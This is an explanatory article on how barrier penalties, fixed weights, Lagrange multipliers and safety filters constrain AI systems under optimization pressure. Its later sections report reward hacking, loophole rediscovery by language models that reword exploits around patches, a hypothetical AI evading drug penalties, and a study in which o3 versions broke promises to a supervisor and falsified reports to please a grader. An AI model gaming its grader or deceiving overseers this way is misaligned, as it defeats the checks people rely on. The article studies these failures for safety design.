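# How well steep barrier penalties constrain AI systems under optimization pressure

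## Penalties, barriers and optimizers: the basic ideas

Designers train an AI system by adjusting its internal numbers until it scores well on some measure. Often they also want one quantity to stay within a limit whatever happens to the score, such as a vehicle's speed, the force of a robot's grip, or how often a chatbot gives dangerous instructions. A common approach is to make the score fall steeply near the limit, so that training steers the system away from it. The idea is older than machine learning. The economist Ragnar Frisch used logarithms in 1955 to hold a calculation inside its limits. *Interior Methods for Nonlinear Optimization* (Forsgren, Gill and Wright, 2002) recounts that by the 1960s the accepted way to solve a constrained problem was to turn it into an unconstrained one with an extra term. Mathematicians then ran their own solvers on their own problems, but a limit on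 an AI system also has to hold against long training runs that exploit any gap in it and against people who try to break it.

### Objectives, constraints and gradient steps

An objective is a function that gives each possible choice a number to be maximized or minimized. For a neural network, a choice is a setting of all its parameters, the numbers (often billions) that training adjusts. Machine learning texts usually minimize the objective and call it a loss or a cost; maximizing a score is the same task with the sign reversed. A constraint is a requirement that some measured quantity g stay at or below a stated limit d. The feasible set contains every choice that meets the constraint, and any other choice is ruled out regardless of its score. Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025), in *Position*, an argument for wider use of constraints in deep learning, stress that improving the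 objective further is always desirable, while a constraint only needs to hold.

Suppose a vehicle has speed x and steering error y, and the objective is to maximize x − ½y². The objective increases with speed and decreases as the steering error grows in either direction. The constraint is x ≤ 1, so g is the speed, d is 1, and the feasible set contains every combination of a speed up to 1 and any steering error.

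Most training proceeds by gradient steps. The gradient lists, for each variable, how fast the objective changes as that variable alone increases. A gradient step changes each variable by its gradient times a small constant, in the direction that improves the objective. *Numerical Computation*, a chapter of the textbook *Deep Learning* by Goodfellow, Bengio and Courville, calls this constant the learning rate. In the speed example, the gradient is 1 for x and −y for y. From x = 0.5 and y = 1, with a learning rate of 0.1, the first step leads to x = 0.6 and y = 0.9, and the second to x = 0.7 and y = 0.81. The steering error shrinks toward zero while the speed rises by 0.1 each step. The sixth step takes the speed to 1.1, which is past the limit, and nothing in the objective lowers it again.

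### Reinforcement learning and optimization pressure

Reinforcement learning applies the same methods to behavior over time. An agent in some state takes an action, receives a reward and arrives in a new state. A policy is the rule that sets the probability of each action in each state. Training looks for the policy with the highest expected return, which is the sum of the rewards with later ones counting for less. Developers train language models this way too. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a scheme in which the model writes responses, a second model that stands in for human preferences scores them, and a penalty grows as the first model drifts from a reference version.

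Optimization pressure is how hard a process pushes toward a higher score. It increases with more training steps, more candidates to pick from, or less restraint in exploiting the best one. Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, defined it as e^(−α), where α is a setting that keeps some randomness in the policy's choice of actions. The policy acts almost at random when the pressure is near 0 and takes whatever action scores best when it is near 1. They optimized a proxy reward in small grid worlds, branching trees and randomly generated environments, and tracked a second reward that represented the true goal. In 19.3% of the experiments, the true reward first rose with the pressure and later fell. This is an example of Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being a good one once it becomes a target.

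*Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) gives an example small enough to check by hand. A generator produces three outputs with probabilities of 49%, 49% and 2%. Their true acceptability is 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4, but a spurious feature distorts their rewards to 0.62, 0.48 and 0.64, so the rarest and worst output scores highest. If a system draws several outputs and keeps the one with the highest reward, average acceptability rises from 0.74 with one draw to 0.84 with four, because the best output usually appears and beats the middling one. With a hundred draws, it falls to 0.47, because the rare output appears in 87% of batches and is chosen whenever it appears.

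*A Vocabulary for Multi-Agent Automated Research Systems* (2026) summarizes the research as showing that the gap between proxy and goal widens as optimization pressure increases, and that this gap is a property of the proxy, regardless of the optimizer's intent. A limit on g can have the same problem, because some instrument or model has to measure g.

### Four ways to impose a limit

The simplest method is a fixed penalty, a term added to the objective to discourage violations, with a weight that the designer picks in advance. In the classical version, the penalty is zero inside the feasible set and positive outside it. The usual version in deep learning, according to Ramirez and colleagues, is cruder and adds the weight times g to the loss everywhere. The limit d does not appear in the formula, so the designer has to search for a weight that brings g to the right level. For a network in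 which at least half the parameters had to be zero, that search took five rounds, each with its own training run. A finite weight also never rules out violation, because a large enough improvement in the rest of the objective can outweigh the penalty.

A barrier is a penalty that grows without bound as a choice nears the limit from inside. Ideally, the penalty would be zero up to the limit and infinite beyond it, but that would give a gradient method no slope to follow. The logarithmic barrier approximates this ideal smoothly by adding −μ log(d − g) to the loss, where g is the constrained quantity, d is its limit and the weight μ sets the barrier's shape. (An alternative from 1961 uses 1/(d − g) instead of the logarithm.) Boyd, Vandenberghe and Nobel, in *Convex Optimization*, compare the barrier to a force field. The objective pushes toward the limit, the barrier pushes back, and the solution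 lies where the forces balance. For a linear constraint, the barrier's force grows as the inverse of the remaining distance. The method has to start inside the feasible set and needs a reliable value of g at every step. Deep learning rarely has such a value, because training estimates g from small batches of data, and the same network can look feasible on one batch and infeasible on the next.

Instead of guessing the penalty weight, a designer can let training adjust it. The adjustable weight is called a Lagrange multiplier, λ. After each step, the algorithm adds a small multiple of g − d to λ, where g is the measured quantity and d is its limit, and never lets λ fall below zero. While g exceeds d, λ rises and later updates put more weight on reducing g. When g is below d, λ falls, and if it reaches zero the model trains as though there were no limit. Because the update rule contains the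 limit directly, the designer can specify what is acceptable in the units of the thing measured. The drawback is that λ usually starts at zero and rises only after a violation.

A safety filter leaves the objective unchanged. It intercepts each proposed action and changes it only as much as needed to satisfy a safety condition. With the speed limit of 1, it would let a command of 0.8 through and reduce 1.4 to 1. In *The Safety Filter*, Hsu, Hu and Fisac (2023) describe the many designs in a common framework, in which a monitor judges each proposed action and an intervention replaces those that fail. One well-known kind, the control barrier function, limits how quickly a system may approach an unsafe state. Most designs come from robotics and control, where learned controllers offer few formal guarantees, as Hess, Piscol and colleagues (2026) note in *Safety filters as a means for ensuring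 functional safety in data-driven control*. Filters could also apply to conversation. *Human-AI Safety* (2024) describes a hypothetical chatbot whose filter alters a reply so that it specifies a microwave-safe bowl. A filter can also handle safety entirely during training. In *FAITH* (2026), a method for complex control systems, the task reward contains no safety term, and safety affects the return only through the filter's changes to the system's actions.

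### A shallow barrier and a steep one

With a logarithmic barrier, the speed example becomes the problem of maximizing x − ½y² + μ log(1 − x). The last term is a penalty that grows as the speed x approaches the limit. For μ = 1, the penalty is 0.69 at half the limit, more than the 0.5 that this speed adds to the objective, and 2.3 at x = 0.9. For μ = 0.01, it is 0.007 and 0.023 at the same speeds, and it rises sharply only very close to the limit. Forsgren and colleagues show the same effect in a problem with two constraints, where the penalized objective comes to resemble the original except very close to the boundary as μ falls from 1 to 0.1.

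A smaller μ makes the barrier's slope gentler at any given speed, but the slope changes faster at the point where it reaches a given value. The slope is μ/(1 − x), which reaches 10 at a distance of 0.1 from the limit when μ = 1, and at a distance of 0.001 when μ = 0.01. At those points the slope is changing at a rate of 100 per unit of speed for μ = 1, and 10,000 for μ = 0.01. A smaller μ therefore makes the barrier steeper in the sense that matters for a gradient method. Such sharp curvature in one direction can slow or destabilize training in the others, including steering, even though the limit doesn't apply to steering.

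The barrier is also lower than the formula suggests. With μ = 0.01, the penalty tends to infinity as the speed approaches 1, but so slowly that it is still only about 0.37 at the highest speed below 1 that a standard 64-bit number can express. The barrier works through its slope, which becomes very steep near the limit, so an optimizer that follows the slope in small enough steps turns back in time. For an optimizer that only tries out speeds and compares scores, the penalty is a weak deterrent because it stays small at nearly every speed below the limit. If that optimizer tries a speed of 1.2, the logarithm is undefined, so the outcome depends on what the programmer wrote for that case.

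### Two meanings of "adaptive optimizer"

For judging whether a limit holds, the most relevant definition of an adaptive optimizer is any process that adjusts its next attempt based on how earlier ones fared under the constraint. Examples include a model's training and a person who rewords a request after each refusal. *Turning Safety into Competence* (2026) describes a benign case, in which robot policies train with a safety filter in place. The policies experience the consequences of every override and learn to do the task in ways that avoid unnecessary ones. If the filter missed some unsafe actions, the same process would favor strategies that get past it.

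Machine learning researchers usually use "optimizer" in a narrower sense, to mean the algorithm that updates a model's parameters during training. *Adam* (Kingma and Ba, 2014) introduced an optimizer that keeps two running averages for each parameter, of its recent gradients and of their squares, and divides the first by the square root of the second. If every gradient becomes a thousand times larger, the factor cancels and the step stays the same. At the default settings, even a single huge gradient after a long run of near-zero gradients moves a parameter only about three times the chosen step size. Under an Adam-type optimizer, a barrier slope of 10,000 therefore pushes a parameter back about as far in one step as a slope of 10.

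AdamW, a close variant, was the default for neural networks for nearly a decade, according to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026). Developers of some large models, including DeepSeek-V4, have since switched to Muon, which transforms the update to a whole matrix of parameters at once, though they still use AdamW for a few parts of the network. *When Does Muon Actually Win?* (2026) measured training time and found Muon faster on vision models and AdamW faster on language models.

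An optimizer can be adaptive in one sense but not the other. An Adam-type optimizer adapts to the size of gradients and has no separate information about where a limit lies. Plain gradient descent does not rescale its steps in this way, but it is adaptive in the wide sense once a penalty feeds into its gradients.

A steeper penalty may help a limit hold during training, when the penalty is part of every gradient. After training, the penalty is gone and only the behavior it shaped remains. Someone can then search for inputs that push the finished system past its limit without incurring any penalty, however small μ was. A filter stays in place at run time, but the same person can search for its gaps.

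## Deciding what the constraint should measure

A speed limit is easy to define because a speedometer measures speed at every moment. Limits on an AI system's behavior usually cover many steps and often concern something no instrument can measure directly. The designer must decide what to measure at each step and how to combine those measurements into the quantity g that must stay at or below d. An optimizer can exploit a mistake in either decision, even if a penalty or filter enforces the limit well.

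### Totals, probabilities and single states

The most common formulation in reinforcement learning is the constrained Markov decision process. Each step t has a cost c(sₜ, aₜ) as well as the usual reward r(sₜ, aₜ), where sₜ is the state and aₜ is the agent's action. The cost might be 1 for a collision and 0 otherwise, or the energy the step consumes. Kushwaha, Ravish and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs*, write the problem as:

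maximize E[Σ γᵗ r(sₜ, aₜ)] subject to E[Σ γᵗ c(sₜ, aₜ)] ≤ d

Here E is the average over all the ways an episode can unfold under the policy, the sum runs over the steps, and γ, which is at most 1, discounts later steps. *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wachi, Shen and Sui, 2024) attributes part of the appeal to the cost having the same structure as the reward. Training can subtract a multiple of the cost from the reward at every step and otherwise proceed as usual.

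The mathematician Eitan Altman showed in 1999 that a finite problem of this kind has an optimal policy that follows the same rule at all times, though the rule may have to randomize. Suppose a delivery robot can take a fast route with reward 10 and cost 40 or a slow one with reward 4 and cost 10, and the limit on expected cost is 25. Always taking the slow route gives a reward of 4. The best policy is to toss a coin between the routes, which gives an average reward of 7 and an average cost of exactly 25, although half of the trips have a cost of 40.

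A limit on average cost can allow rare episodes with very high costs. With the same limit of 25, a steady policy with a cost of 20 in every episode passes, and so does an erratic one with a cost of 0 in 99 episodes and 2,000 in the hundredth, because both average 20. A logarithmic barrier on the average adds −μ log(25 − 20) to the loss in both cases, whatever the value of μ, so a steeper barrier gives the steady policy no advantage. If the erratic policy earns slightly more reward, training will select it. Testing may also miss the difference. If each episode has an independent 1% chance of a 2,000 cost, a trial of 100 episodes will contain no such episode about 37% of the time.

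Other forms of the constraint do separate the two policies. In the table, C is the total cost of one episode, without discounting.

| Requirement | Formula | Steady policy | Erratic policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average cost | E[C] ≤ 25 | passes (20) | passes (20) |
| Probability of an expensive episode | P(C > 25) ≤ 0.005 | passes (0) | fails (0.01) |
| Average of the worst 5% of episodes | CVaR(C) ≤ 25 | passes (20) | fails (400) |
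| Every episode | P(C ≤ 25) = 1 | passes | fails |

The probability bound does not measure how bad a violation is, so an episode with a cost of 26 counts the same as one with a cost of 2,000. Conditional value at risk (CVaR) accounts for severity by averaging the worst cases. Investors use it to limit rare large losses. Kushwaha and colleagues note that such risk measures usually break the linear structure of the standard problem and need specialized algorithms.

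Often the concern is whether something bad ever happens during an episode. The corresponding requirement, a joint chance constraint, is P(sₜ is unsafe for at least one t) ≤ δ. It is hard to solve directly, and Wachi and colleagues describe a common substitute, which is to cap the expected number of unsafe steps. The substitute is valid because any episode with a violation contains at least one unsafe step:

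P(at least one unsafe step) ≤ E[number of unsafe steps]

*Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) builds a limit on the probability of any violation into the cost function. In an episode of T + 1 steps, each unsafe state costs 1 − δ/(T + 1) and each safe state costs −δ/(T + 1). Without discounting, the costs add up to N − δ, where N is the number of unsafe steps. If the expected total is at most zero, the expected number of unsafe steps is at most δ, and so is the probability of any violation.

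A policy can meet a limit on the probability of a violation and still exceed the same limit on the expected count of violations. A robot that falls in 1% of episodes and then lies on the floor for 50 steps has a violation probability of 0.01 but an expected count of 0.5, so a cap of 0.01 on the count would reject it. Discounting can instead make a limit too lenient. With γ = 0.99, a collision at step 500 counts for less than 1% of a collision at the start, so an optimizer can satisfy a discounted limit by postponing its collisions. For the cost function above, the resulting error shrinks in proportion to 1 − γ, and a tighter constant removes it but makes the policy more conservative.

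The strictest form applies to every state and action, requiring c(sₜ, aₜ) ≤ d at every step t with probability 1. Kushwaha and colleagues give the example of torque on a robot's joints, since exceeding the maximum once can permanently damage the hardware. Other examples are the distance between a car and its neighbors, the dose of a drug, and the voltage on a power line. The limit can also change over time, as a road's speed limit does. A weaker variant bounds only the expected cost at each step, so individual violations can still occur while the average stays within the limit. Because learning alone rarely guarantees a condition on every state, designers often use a safety filter to enforce it.

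The right form of constraint depends on how the harm accumulates. Wear on a machine adds up, so a limit on the total is reasonable, but a crash calls for a stricter limit because successful trips do not offset it. Stricter forms are harder to verify. To be 95% confident that a failure probability is below 0.1%, a tester needs about 3,000 independent episodes without a failure, and no number of failure-free episodes proves that the probability is zero.

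### The nearest unblocked strategy

Each of these forms takes the cost function as given. If c leaves out something harmful, even a perfect guarantee on c leaves the harm in place, and optimization has a tendency to find what the designer left out. Arbital's *Nearest unblocked strategy*, an entry in an online reference work, sets out why. The argument has four steps:

1. An optimizer ranks its options by an objective U, and the option X comes out on top.
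2. The designers object to X. They define a category of forbidden options that includes X and subtract a penalty P from the score of everything in it.
3. Options outside the category keep their old scores. The best of them, X′, becomes the new optimum as soon as P exceeds U(X) − U(X′).
4. Options that resemble X usually share whatever made X score well. X′ is therefore likely to be a close relative of X, and may do much the same harm.

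Suppose X scores 100, X′ scores 99, and a harmless option scores 60. With a penalty of 0.5 on X, the optimizer still picks X. With any penalty above 1, whether two or ten million, it picks X′. It picks the harmless option only if the forbidden category also includes X′ and every other option that scores above 60.

A barrier does not change which option scores higher if the measured quantity g is zero for both X′ and the harmless option. Both incur the same penalty, −μ log d, so the difference between their scores remains 39 for every μ. Steepness matters when g measures degrees of resemblance to X. X′ is then penalized for its resemblance, and a stronger penalty moves the choice further from X, but only along the dimensions that g measures.

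Arbital gives the example of an AI system whose objective is human happiness. When it plans to give people heroin, its programmers subtract 100 points for doing so. The system then plans to give people cocaine, and after the programmers penalize all the known drugs, it plans to research a new one. In later rounds, it plans to build a separate machine to administer the heroin, pay humans to administer it, and run an advertising campaign to get people to take it voluntarily. Once the programmers have penalized all of these, the system goes back to taking out the garbage, and the problem looks solved. Then the system becomes more capable and gains a new option, which is to alter human brains so that they produce their own opiates.

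The argument depends on three conditions. The system must search for whatever meets its criterion, so that blocking one option leads it to another. The domain must be too rich for anyone to list all the relevant neighbors of X. The system must also lack a complete specification of what its designers value. Tic-tac-toe fails the second condition, because a designer who forbids the center square can check that no other square is almost the center. Chess fails the third, because the rules define exactly what counts as winning.

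These conditions suggest which constraints are vulnerable. A torque limit mostly avoids the problem because the sensor directly measures torque, which is what breaks the joint. The constraint "Do not manipulate the user" is fully vulnerable because any measurable proxy for manipulation covers only some of the ways to manipulate someone.

### Eurisko's fleets

An early case is Eurisko, a program that Douglas Lenat, then at Stanford University, built to discover concepts and rules of thumb. In 1981 it easily won a tournament of the naval wargame Traveller, according to the Alicia Patterson Foundation's *Eurisko, the Computer with a Mind of Its Own*. Contestants designed fleets under many published rules on cost, weight, armor and fuel. Lenat's account, *Nature of Heuristics II* (1983), describes how several of Eurisko's designs led the organizers to change those rules.

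One rule required each fleet to hold back a minimum share of its tonnage as fuel tenders, away from the battle. Eurisko's fleet used warships as the tenders. When a front-line ship suffered moderate damage, it traded places with a fresh warship from the rear. The rules explicitly permitted this exchange, but players had used it only in desperation near the end of a stalemate. For 1982 the directors made the exchange slower. Lenat thought the rule changes introduced more loopholes than they removed. In one new loophole, a damaged ship fired on itself and sank so that it would not reduce the fleet's agility. The 1981 fleet also included a tiny, unarmed ship so agile that nothing could hit it. After the organizers banned it, the next fleet relied on a ship with massive weapons and no defense.

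The organizers banned exploits outright, which amounts to an infinitely steep penalty, and new ones still appeared. The case is weaker evidence about autonomous optimizers than its reputation suggests. Lenat helped with the designs, and he writes that Eurisko found another of its tricks, fighters that needed no carrier, more or less by accident and without appreciating its significance. The count of loopholes is also his own impression. The case does show that a human and a machine searching together got around specific prohibitions in a rich set of rules.

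### Patches under reinforcement learning

Liu, Mou and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society*, ran a similar contest with a language model and many more rounds. They built 72 simulated institutions, 32 of them based on real regulations with loopholes that legislators, courts or companies later closed. They removed those fixes and trained the model to write plans that scored well under the remaining rules. Whenever a plan exploited a loophole, the system wrote a plain-language patch and added it to the rules. Any later plan that violated a patch received zero reward.

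The model trained this way rediscovered loopholes corresponding to 61% of the historical fixes without being asked to look for them. In five environments, the researchers extended training from 10 rounds to 100. Scores peaked early, but the number of loopholes kept growing. Many of the later plans substituted X′ for X by keeping the mechanism of an earlier exploit and changing its wording to comply with the patch, including in the environments based on drug patents and credit cards.

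Liu and colleagues also tested steepness directly by multiplying the penalties already in the scoring rules by factors from 0 to 20 in all 32 historical environments. Larger penalties delayed the model's first successful loophole but had little effect on how many of the historical loopholes it eventually found. One of the model's plans, from an environment about airline tickets, suggests why. The airline could suspend a traveler's frequent flyer account for breaking the terms of carriage. The plan advised booking cheap connecting flights, skipping the last segment, and not linking the account to those bookings. A traveler who did this would be unlikely to have the account suspended, so increasing the penalty would do little to deter them.

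The experiment has limits. One language model simulated each institution, and another judged whether a plan matched a historical loophole, though the judge agreed with human reviewers on 93 of 100 cases. The loopholes were public, so some may have appeared in the pretraining data of the model that produced the plans. Sampling many plans from that model without further training recovered 54% of the fixes. On invented institutions, training did no better than the best of the simpler search methods. The experiment therefore supports the finding about patches and penalties more strongly than any claim that reinforcement learning is uniquely good at finding loopholes.

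### Replies to the argument

One reply is that patches, though incomplete, can serve as examples. A cleaning robot given separate rules against breaking white, blue and red vases should infer that it ought not to break vases of any color. Given enough patches from different areas, it might infer restrictions that nobody wrote down. But several general rules can fit the same patches, including "avoid whatever the humans notice", which leads to concealment. Arbital also objects that human values have so many relevant dimensions that a set of labeled examples is unlikely to cover them all.

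*Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment on language models that comes close to testing this reply. The researchers trained a model to write a counselor's responses to patients, using a reward model that predicts which response a psychologist would prefer. Every five training steps, another language model checked a sample of the responses for bad habits that the reward model seemed to score highly, and could add one penalty. Each penalized habit in a response lowered its score by 0.5 points. Over 200 steps the method, Dynalize, produced 20 penalties. Rare habits vanished within a few steps, but the most common ones persisted at low rates, so the list of active penalties tended to grow.

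The researchers then retrained the reward model on the habits they had discovered, so that it could generalize from the patches. Reward hacking, in which the score keeps rising while quality falls, still occurred. Continuing to add penalties during training worked better than relying on the retrained reward model alone. This suggests that a reward model can't generalize from 20 patches to everything the designers would object to, though a larger and more varied set might work better.

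The same experiment shows that patching can be worth doing. On an outside benchmark of counseling quality, the model trained with evolving penalties averaged 3.84 late in training, compared with 3.39 for the one trained on the reward model alone. Without any penalties, over 90% of replies showed at least one of the same 20 habits, so the reward model was probably encouraging many of them from the start. The new penalties therefore don't necessarily mean that one habit replaced another.

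A second reply is to list what is allowed. Arbital itself recommends that the system choose only among strategies that people have positively approved. An allowlist fails more safely than a list of prohibitions because it excludes any option nobody thought of. It works well where the options are few and separate, such as a set of approved doses. However, permitted actions can combine into a harmful plan. Trading places was explicitly legal in the naval game. In the simulated institutions, every plan that earned a reward consisted of actions from a predefined list, and Liu and colleagues warn that a plan may become harmful only when a model combines several individually permissible actions. An allowlist of whole plans would avoid this, but it would be much less convenient because someone would have to judge each plan.

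Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, gave a different answer in a comment on Arbital's entry. He agreed with most of the argument but doubted that anyone would build a system to maximize an explicit goal and rule out bad solutions with ad hoc penalties, because the approach looked "totally doomed". His prediction has proved wrong, since Dynalize is a sophisticated way of adding such penalties. Its reward model is learned from human judgments, though, which is closer to what Christiano had in mind than a fixed definition of happiness.

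Penalties have succeeded most clearly in a setting where the designers could recognize the whole forbidden category. In *Countdown-Code* (2026), a testbed where a model can exploit a known loophole, a flat penalty for every detected exploit allowed performance on the real task to recover and keep improving. The penalty didn't need to be steep, but the method did need reliable information during training about whether the model had cheated or solved the task. With that information, the penalty covers X′ as well as X. Designers often lack it in the open-ended tasks where they most want a constraint.

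### When the measurement becomes the goal

A model may learn to work out what a measure rewards, rather than stumbling on gaps in it one at a time. One piece of evidence comes from *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026), which tested DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a version of V3 with additional reinforcement learning, on identical tasks involving tools. V3 exploited flaws in the tasks at a rate of 0.6%, compared with 13.9% for R1-Zero. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) cites these figures as suggestive evidence from a single model family.

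In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues at Apollo Research and OpenAI (2026) looked for the underlying motive. They call a model reward-seeking if it forms beliefs about what its grader, the process that scores its outputs, rewards and acts on those beliefs. Ordinary tests cannot detect this as long as the grader rewards what the developers want, so the researchers made the two conflict. They trained one copy of a model on thousands of invented documents in which the grader rewarded task completion at all costs and company leaders wanted honesty. They trained a second copy on documents with these preferences reversed. The documents described the preferences without describing how any model behaved.

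They applied this to versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of a single reinforcement learning run without safety training. In one test, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, and then could finish its coding task only by breaking the promise. A late version broke it 87% of the time when it had learned that the grader rewarded completion, and 9% when it had learned that the grader rewarded honesty. For an early version, the rates were 40% and 24%. The gap between the two rates also widened during training in a second test, about falsifying reports.

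The researchers found a similar trend with harmless preferences, such as whether code uses single or double quotation marks. Averaged over 14 coding evaluations, later versions sided more with the grader against users, company leaders or the law, while their choices in conflicts that did not involve the grader changed comparatively little. The rise was clear in two of the four main evaluations, and results were mixed in the others. In a separate comparison, a model that had learned to cheat on coding tests shifted its style toward the grader's preference by 86 percentage points, compared with 33 for the original model. For another pair of models, the shift was 15 points compared with 2. The o3 results come from one training run and mostly short programming tasks, so the size of the effect elsewhere is uncertain.

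The low rate of 9% is as important as the high one to a designer choosing what to measure. The late version mostly kept its promise when it believed that honesty earned the reward, so a test of honesty under that belief would have made the constraint look secure. A reward-seeking model that correctly predicts its grader receives the same score as a model that shares the developers' aims, and Højmark and colleagues point out that training then cannot penalize the strategy itself. A steeper penalty for dishonesty lowers a model's score further when the grader catches it, but both kinds of model still receive identical scores wherever the grader detects no dishonesty.

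## Choosing between barriers, fixed penalties and learned multipliers

After choosing a quantity g and a limit d, the designer chooses what to add to the loss to keep g within the limit during training. The table lists the main candidates. The designer fixes the weights w, ρ, α and μ in advance, while training adjusts λ at a separate learning rate, η.

| Method | Term added to the loss |
|---|---|
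| Fixed linear weight | w·g |
| Quadratic penalty | (ρ/2)·max(0, g − d)² |
| Hinge penalty | α·max(0, g − d) |
| Logarithmic barrier | −μ log(d − g) |
| Inverse barrier | μ/(d − g) |
| Lagrange multiplier | λ(g − d), with λ ← max(0, λ + η(g − d)) after each step |
| Augmented Lagrangian | [max(0, λ + ρ(g − d))² − λ²]/(2ρ), with a similar update of λ |

The usual penalty in deep learning is a fixed linear weight, which acts even where g is already acceptable. The augmented Lagrangian dates from 1969 and combines a multiplier with a quadratic penalty. Near the limit d and beyond it, its formula reduces to λ(g − d) + (ρ/2)(g − d)².

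### Solving the speed example

The speed example maximizes x − ½y² subject to x ≤ 1, where x is speed and y is steering error. Every method brings y to zero, so only x matters. Each extra unit of speed lowers the loss by 1, which pushes x toward the limit with constant force. Each method settles at the speed where its penalty term raises the loss at the same rate.

The logarithmic barrier has a slope of μ/(1 − x), which equals 1 at x = 1 − μ, so a weight of 0.01 gives a speed of 0.99. The inverse barrier has a slope of μ/(1 − x)², which equals 1 at x = 1 − √μ, so the same weight gives a speed of 0.9. Both barriers keep the speed slightly below the limit of 1.

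The quadratic penalty has a slope of ρ(x − 1) above the limit, and the solution settles at x = 1 + 1/ρ. This violates the limit for any finite ρ, because the slope is zero at the limit and grows only with the violation. The classical remedy is to solve the problem repeatedly with increasingly heavy penalties. *Mathematical Foundations of Deep Learning* (2026) presents this procedure but notes that constrained algorithms are rare in network training. *Sample-wise Constrained Learning via a Sequential Penalty Approach* (2026) reports an exception, in which a network was trained to classify and reconstruct images of handwritten digits with a limit on the reconstruction error. Several settings of the penalty schedule gave good accuracy and satisfied most of the constraints, both in training and on test images.

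A hinge penalty has a slope of α once the speed x passes 1. If α is greater than 1, the loss falls up to the limit and rises after it, so the speed settles at exactly 1. The penalty never outweighs the gain if α is less than 1, and the speed increases forever. Mathematicians call a penalty exact when its minimum coincides with the constrained optimum. *Neural Slack Variables for Shape Constraints* (Wiedemann, Jacquier and Gonon, 2026) points out that a hinge penalty can be exact at a finite weight, while a quadratic one is generally exact only as its weight tends to infinity.

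The fixed linear weight does worst. The loss becomes (w − 1)x, so the speed rises without limit if w is below 1 and falls without limit if w is above 1. If w is exactly 1, every speed gives the same loss.

With a Lagrange multiplier, the forces balance when λ = 1, and λ stops changing when x = 1. If λ* is the balancing value of λ, raising the limit by a small amount would improve the objective by λ* times that amount. But the plain update rule never reaches this point. Suppose both learning rates are 0.1, and training starts at a speed of x = 0.5 with λ = 0. λ stays at zero until the speed passes 1, and by the time λ has risen to 1, the speed is about 2. λ keeps rising to about 2 while the speed comes back down. The speed then drops to about 0, and the cycle repeats about every 63 steps. The average speed is 1, but the vehicle is over the limit half the time.

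The augmented Lagrangian removes the cycle. The classical algorithm fully minimizes the loss for the current λ, then adds ρ(x − 1) to λ. Starting from λ = 0, the first minimum is at 1 + 1/ρ, as for a quadratic penalty. The update then raises λ to exactly 1, and the second minimum is at x = 1. This works for any positive ρ, so the penalty does not have to be steep. Full minimization takes too much compute for a neural network, so in practice one gradient step replaces it. The quadratic term then damps the oscillation, and with learning rates of 0.1, a ρ of about 2 is enough to stop it.

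Deep learning practitioners more often use PI control, short for proportional-integral control, which leaves the loss alone and changes the multiplier's update:

λ ← max(0, λ + η(g − d) + ω(g − g_previous))

The added term raises λ faster while g is growing and restrains it while g is shrinking. Ramirez and Lacoste-Julien (2025), in *Dual Optimistic Ascent (PI Control) is the Augmented Lagrangian Method in Disguise*, proved that for a constraint g = d, the two repairs produce the same sequence of model parameters when ω = ρ and the starting values match. For a limit g ≤ d, the sequences differ, but both methods can settle at the same solutions. The result assumes one gradient step per multiplier update. With several steps per update, PI control loses the guarantee, and Ramirez and Lacoste-Julien recommend the explicit augmented Lagrangian.

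### When the objective pushes harder

These solutions assume a fixed objective. If an optimizer finds a way to earn ten times as much reward per unit of speed, the objective becomes 10x, and the methods respond very differently.

| Method | Speed when the objective is x | Speed when the objective is 10x |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed linear weight, w = 2 | falls without end | rises without end |
| Quadratic penalty, ρ = 100 | 1.01 | 1.10 |
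| Hinge penalty, α = 2 | 1 | rises without end |
| Logarithmic barrier, μ = 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.999 |
| Inverse barrier, μ = 0.01 | 0.9 | 0.968 |
| Multiplier with PI control or an augmented Lagrangian | 1 (λ = 1) | 1 (λ = 10) |

The hinge penalty fails abruptly. A weight of 2 holds the limit exactly against the original objective, but against the stronger one there is no point where the optimizer settles. The quadratic penalty degrades in proportion to the objective's strength, so the violation is ten times larger. A barrier has no maximum slope, so some point inside the limit always balances the objective, provided the optimizer's steps are small enough not to jump across the barrier. The damped multiplier also adapts, but only in response to violations, so the speed stays above 1 while λ climbs from 1 to 10.

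### The case against fixed weights

Ramirez and colleagues criticize the fixed linear weight, partly for the effort of tuning it. They trained a linear classifier on 400 points from two classes, requiring the average predicted probability of one class to be at least 70%. They tried the same 20 numbers, spanning six orders of magnitude, first as penalty weights and then as learning rates for a multiplier. None of the penalty weights came within a percentage point of the target. A weight of 1 gave 54%, and the next one, 2.15, gave 75% with an accuracy of 74%. The multiplier hit the target at 15 of the 20 learning rates, with an accuracy of 84%, and missed only where the rate was too low for the multiplier to rise in time.

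The multiplier ended at 1.83, between those two weights, and Ramirez and colleagues concede that a finer search might well find a usable weight there. The experiment shows that tuning a fixed weight takes a lot of computing time, but it doesn't show that tuning can't succeed. Using the multiplier made a run about 5% longer, and under 2% longer in a larger experiment on sparse networks, which is much less time than another run would take.

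They also argue that fixed weights weaken accountability. Raising the limit d visibly relaxes a requirement, but lowering the weight w relaxes it in a way that looks like routine tuning, and there is no stated level to check the result against. A language model that should never give unsafe responses might then give a few in exchange for slightly more helpfulness, without any record of that trade-off.

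Their mathematical objection is that sometimes no penalty weight works. Their example is to minimize cos x subject to sin x ≤ ε, for x between 0 and π/2. They adapted it from Degrave and Korshunova's blog post *Why are machine learning algorithms hard to tune?*, which criticizes adding losses together. Since cos x falls as x rises, the best allowed choice is the largest x that meets the constraint, which is arcsin ε.

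With a fixed weight, the loss is cos x + w sin x, which is concave over the whole interval, so its minimum is always at one of the ends. The loss is 1 at x = 0 and w at x = π/2, so any w below 1 leads to π/2, where sin x = 1 and the constraint fails. Any w above 1 leads to x = 0, where the constraint holds with room to spare but the objective is as bad as possible. Setting w to the correct multiplier λ* doesn't help, because the constrained optimum is not a minimum of the weighted sum.

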